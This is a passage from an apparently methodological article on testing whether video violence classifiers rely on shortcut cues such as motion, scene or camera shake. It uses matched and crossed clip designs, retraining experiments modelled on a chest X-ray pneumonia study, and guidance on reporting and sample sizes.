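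Another group's model kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, as a model that really detects fractures should, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match in that group's data. Their own model was quite weak. It used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to reduce each image to ten numbers, and may never have been able to detect a fracture. A violence classifier that fails on matched clips could likewise be too weak to recognise violence, whichever cues it used on unmatched clips.

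Matching clips on motion is also difficult because violence usually involves movement. The dataset may have no nonviolent clips with as much motion as the most frantic fights, so those fights would be dropped and the remaining pairs could be unusually hard to classify. The researchers should therefore report how many violent clips they dropped and how well people classify the rest. They should match the amount of motion but not its form, since a classifier would have little basis for telling apart two clips with identical arm movements and contact.

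### Step 4: Every combination of violence and cue

A crossed design includes clips with violence and the cue, with either one alone, and with neither. Suppose the cue is fast movement and a classifier flags these shares of the clips:

| | Fast movement | Little movement |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Brawls: 0.95 | Chokeholds, threats with a knife: 0.55 |
| No violence | Dancing, football: 0.45 | Sitting, talking: 0.05 |

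Where movement and violence coincide, the classifier is right about 95% of brawls and 95% of quiet scenes, so its accuracy is 0.95. Where they conflict, it is right about 55% of chokeholds and 55% of dances. Accuracy across the whole crossed design, with equally many clips of each kind, is 0.75. The two effects are

violence: [(0.95 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.50

movement: [(0.95 − 0.55) + (0.45 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.40.

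This classifier responds to both violence and movement, and somewhat more to violence. Its accuracy on the conflicting clips is 0.55. That accuracy would still be 0.95 if the classifier responded only to violence, and would be 0.05 if it responded only to movement. Although 0.55 is close to chance, the classifier isn't guessing, because it would then flag all four kinds of clip equally often.

The same figures predict its accuracy on other datasets. If movement agrees with the label in a share t of clips, and the flag rates stay the same, accuracy is

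0.95·t + 0.55·(1 − t).

That gives 94% for t = 0.98 and 82% for t = 0.67. A developer could use this to judge whether the classifier suits a quiet car park or a nightclub.

The apparent effect of violence could come from another cue that differs between the rows, such as how close together people are. Part of the apparent effect of movement could arise because a chokehold is harder to see than a brawl, but that can't explain why the classifier flags 45% of dances and only 5% of quiet conversations.

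The effects also depend on the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the threshold by one standard deviation would reduce the effects to about 0.40 and 0.34. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Under the same assumption, it would be 0.99 for brawls against quiet scenes, 0.89 for violent against non-violent clips with equal movement, and 0.57 for chokeholds against dances.

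Crossing violence with all five cues would take 64 kinds of clip, so testing one cue at a time and keeping the others roughly equal would be simpler. Checking the test on a classifier with a known shortcut would also be sensible. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object. When the texture matched the object in 75% of training pictures, simple classifiers trained on pretrained features were 91% accurate on pictures where the two matched and 45% accurate where they conflicted. When the texture was unrelated to the object in training, accuracy was 58% and 57%, respectively.

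Results for one network may not apply to another, even if both were trained on the same data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained robot-control models on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. Some models did the task that had been filmed from that viewpoint in training instead of the one in the instruction, while others never made this mistake.

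### Finding, filming or generating the clips

Public datasets probably contain plenty of brawls and quiet scenes but few chokeholds with little movement. Hard negatives can provide examples of harmless movement and contact, and swapping backgrounds can separate the action from its setting. Researchers would have to film or generate much of the remaining footage.

Actors can perform a fight and a dance in the same place, with the same camera and clothes. Filming is feasible, since Ciampi and colleagues made 1,400 clips with ten actors on one bus. Actors can get hurt even in staged fights, so the study needs a fight choreographer. The actors should also agree in advance to how others may use the footage.

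Rendering takes less time per clip. Băltărețu and colleagues produced 8,400 clips in six batches of five to six hours each. They preferred rendering to actors, who never repeat a movement exactly, and to video generators, which can introduce visual errors. Fights between two people would take more work to render.

If a laboratory uses a video generator, it should generate both the violent and the nonviolent clips, because real fights and generated dances would differ in origin as well as violence. A difference in frame rate can also matter a lot. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a detector of generated video had an AUC of about 0.99 when the real clips had only three frames per second. The AUC fell to 0.785 when the generated clips had the same rate. Exporting all clips with the same settings removes such differences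 from the files, though *AV-FABLE* notes that a generator can still leave traces in the picture.

Generated violence injures nobody, but realistic clips could mislead people if they spread, so the laboratory should restrict access to them. The victims in real footage seldom agreed to its use as test data. Rizwan and colleagues kept all their videos on local storage and showed no real faces in their figures. Annotators also need to be free to skip clips or stop, since relabelling means spending hours watching people get hurt.

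### Changing the cue in the training data

The crossed test measures how much a finished classifier depends on a cue. To find out whether the training data caused that dependence, researchers can change how well the cue predicts the label in that data and train again. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) did this with chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

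About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Comparing images within one hospital is a simple form of matching, and it removed much of the network's apparent success.

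Zech and colleagues then made five training sets of equal size and with the same overall pneumonia rate. Only the rates at the two hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

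The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from those hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the improvement at the other hospitals is clear.

The original network, trained on both hospitals with their natural rates, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the networks each trained on one hospital, though the intervals overlap. It would have seemed the best of the three by transfer score alone, despite the large drop within each hospital.

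A violence study could do the same with existing footage. The researchers would train one group of networks on clips where camera shake is equally common in both classes, and another on the same number of clips where it appears mostly in the violent ones. If the second group did better than the first on held-out clips but worse on the target dataset, camera shake would be a shortcut that the training data had created.

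### Step 5: Reporting the result

For every test, the researchers should report the AUC and the accuracy at two thresholds, one set on the source dataset and the other on perhaps 100 labelled target clips kept out of the test. The difference between the two accuracies shows how much of a failure is only a threshold shift.

The researchers train each network several times with different random seeds. In one run, Ganesh found that adding measurements of people's positions to another description of the video improved the AUC, and the interval for the improvement excluded zero. The effect changed direction in other runs, and Ganesh withdrew the finding.

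Confidence intervals for the AUC should come from resampling source videos, because two clips of the same fight are not independent. The computer draws videos at random with replacement, includes all the clips from each, and recalculates the AUC. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Cheng and colleagues recorded the source of every RWF-2000 clip, which makes this easy. For datasets without such a record, the search for duplicates can help group the clips.

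The number of clips depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the researchers want to distinguish a false alarm rate of 20% on quiet scenes from 30% on dances. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false finding, each kind of clip needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290,

or about 1,160 clips for all four kinds. If every video supplied two clips of the same kind, and the classifier's answers on them had a correlation of 0.5, the number would rise by half to about 435 of each. A difference as large as 5% against 45% needs only about 15 of each by the same formula, which is rough for such small numbers. A cheap pilot could therefore find a strong shortcut.

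The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a negligible difference. Rizwan and colleagues set a limit of 0.02 AUC. Their face model differed from the background model by −0.007, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.010. They found no advantage for the face model but didn't claim the two were equal, because their test for equality narrowly failed.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what would happen if a classifier relied on only one thing. It has no column for step 5 because a new threshold could improve accuracy in every row.

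| Relies on | Step 1: relabelled, shared videos removed | Step 2: compared with baselines on the target | Step 3: matched clips | Step 4: crossed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of violence | Improves if the old labels used another definition | Beats all of them | AUC stays high | Flags violence with or without the cue |
| Scene | Little change | About equal to the scene baseline | AUC near 0.5 once places match | Flags calm scenes in typical fight locations, misses fights elsewhere |
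| Camera | Little change | About equal to the camera baseline | AUC near 0.5 once camera movement matches | Flags shaky harmless clips, misses fights filmed by a still camera |
| Crowd | Little change | About equal to the crowd baseline | AUC near 0.5 once numbers and distances match | Flags peaceful crowds, misses fights between two people |
| Motion | Little change | About equal to the motion baseline | AUC near 0.5 once the amount of motion matches | Flags dancing, misses chokeholds |
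| Provenance | Falls if it had memorised shared videos | About equal to the provenance baseline | AUC near 0.5 once origin and quality match | Flags harmless clips with the watermark, misses fights without it |

An AUC near 0.5 on matched clips that people classify easily would refute the claim that the classifier has learned the concept of violence. So would an accuracy well below 0.5 on the conflicting clips, because the classifier would then be following the cue instead of whether the clip is violent. Even a clear effect of movement, like the 0.40 in the example, would show that the classifier doesn't respond only to violence.

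A high AUC after matching on a particular cue, together with a clear effect of violence in the crossed test, would refute the claim that the classifier uses only that cue. The 0.50 in the example would rule out reliance on movement alone. By the likelihood-ratio argument, such results are strong evidence because a classifier that used only that cue would very rarely produce them. They don't rule out reliance on a cue that nobody measured, such as facial expressions or people falling. A laboratory that suspected such a cue would have to add it to the baselines and run the matched and crossed tests again.
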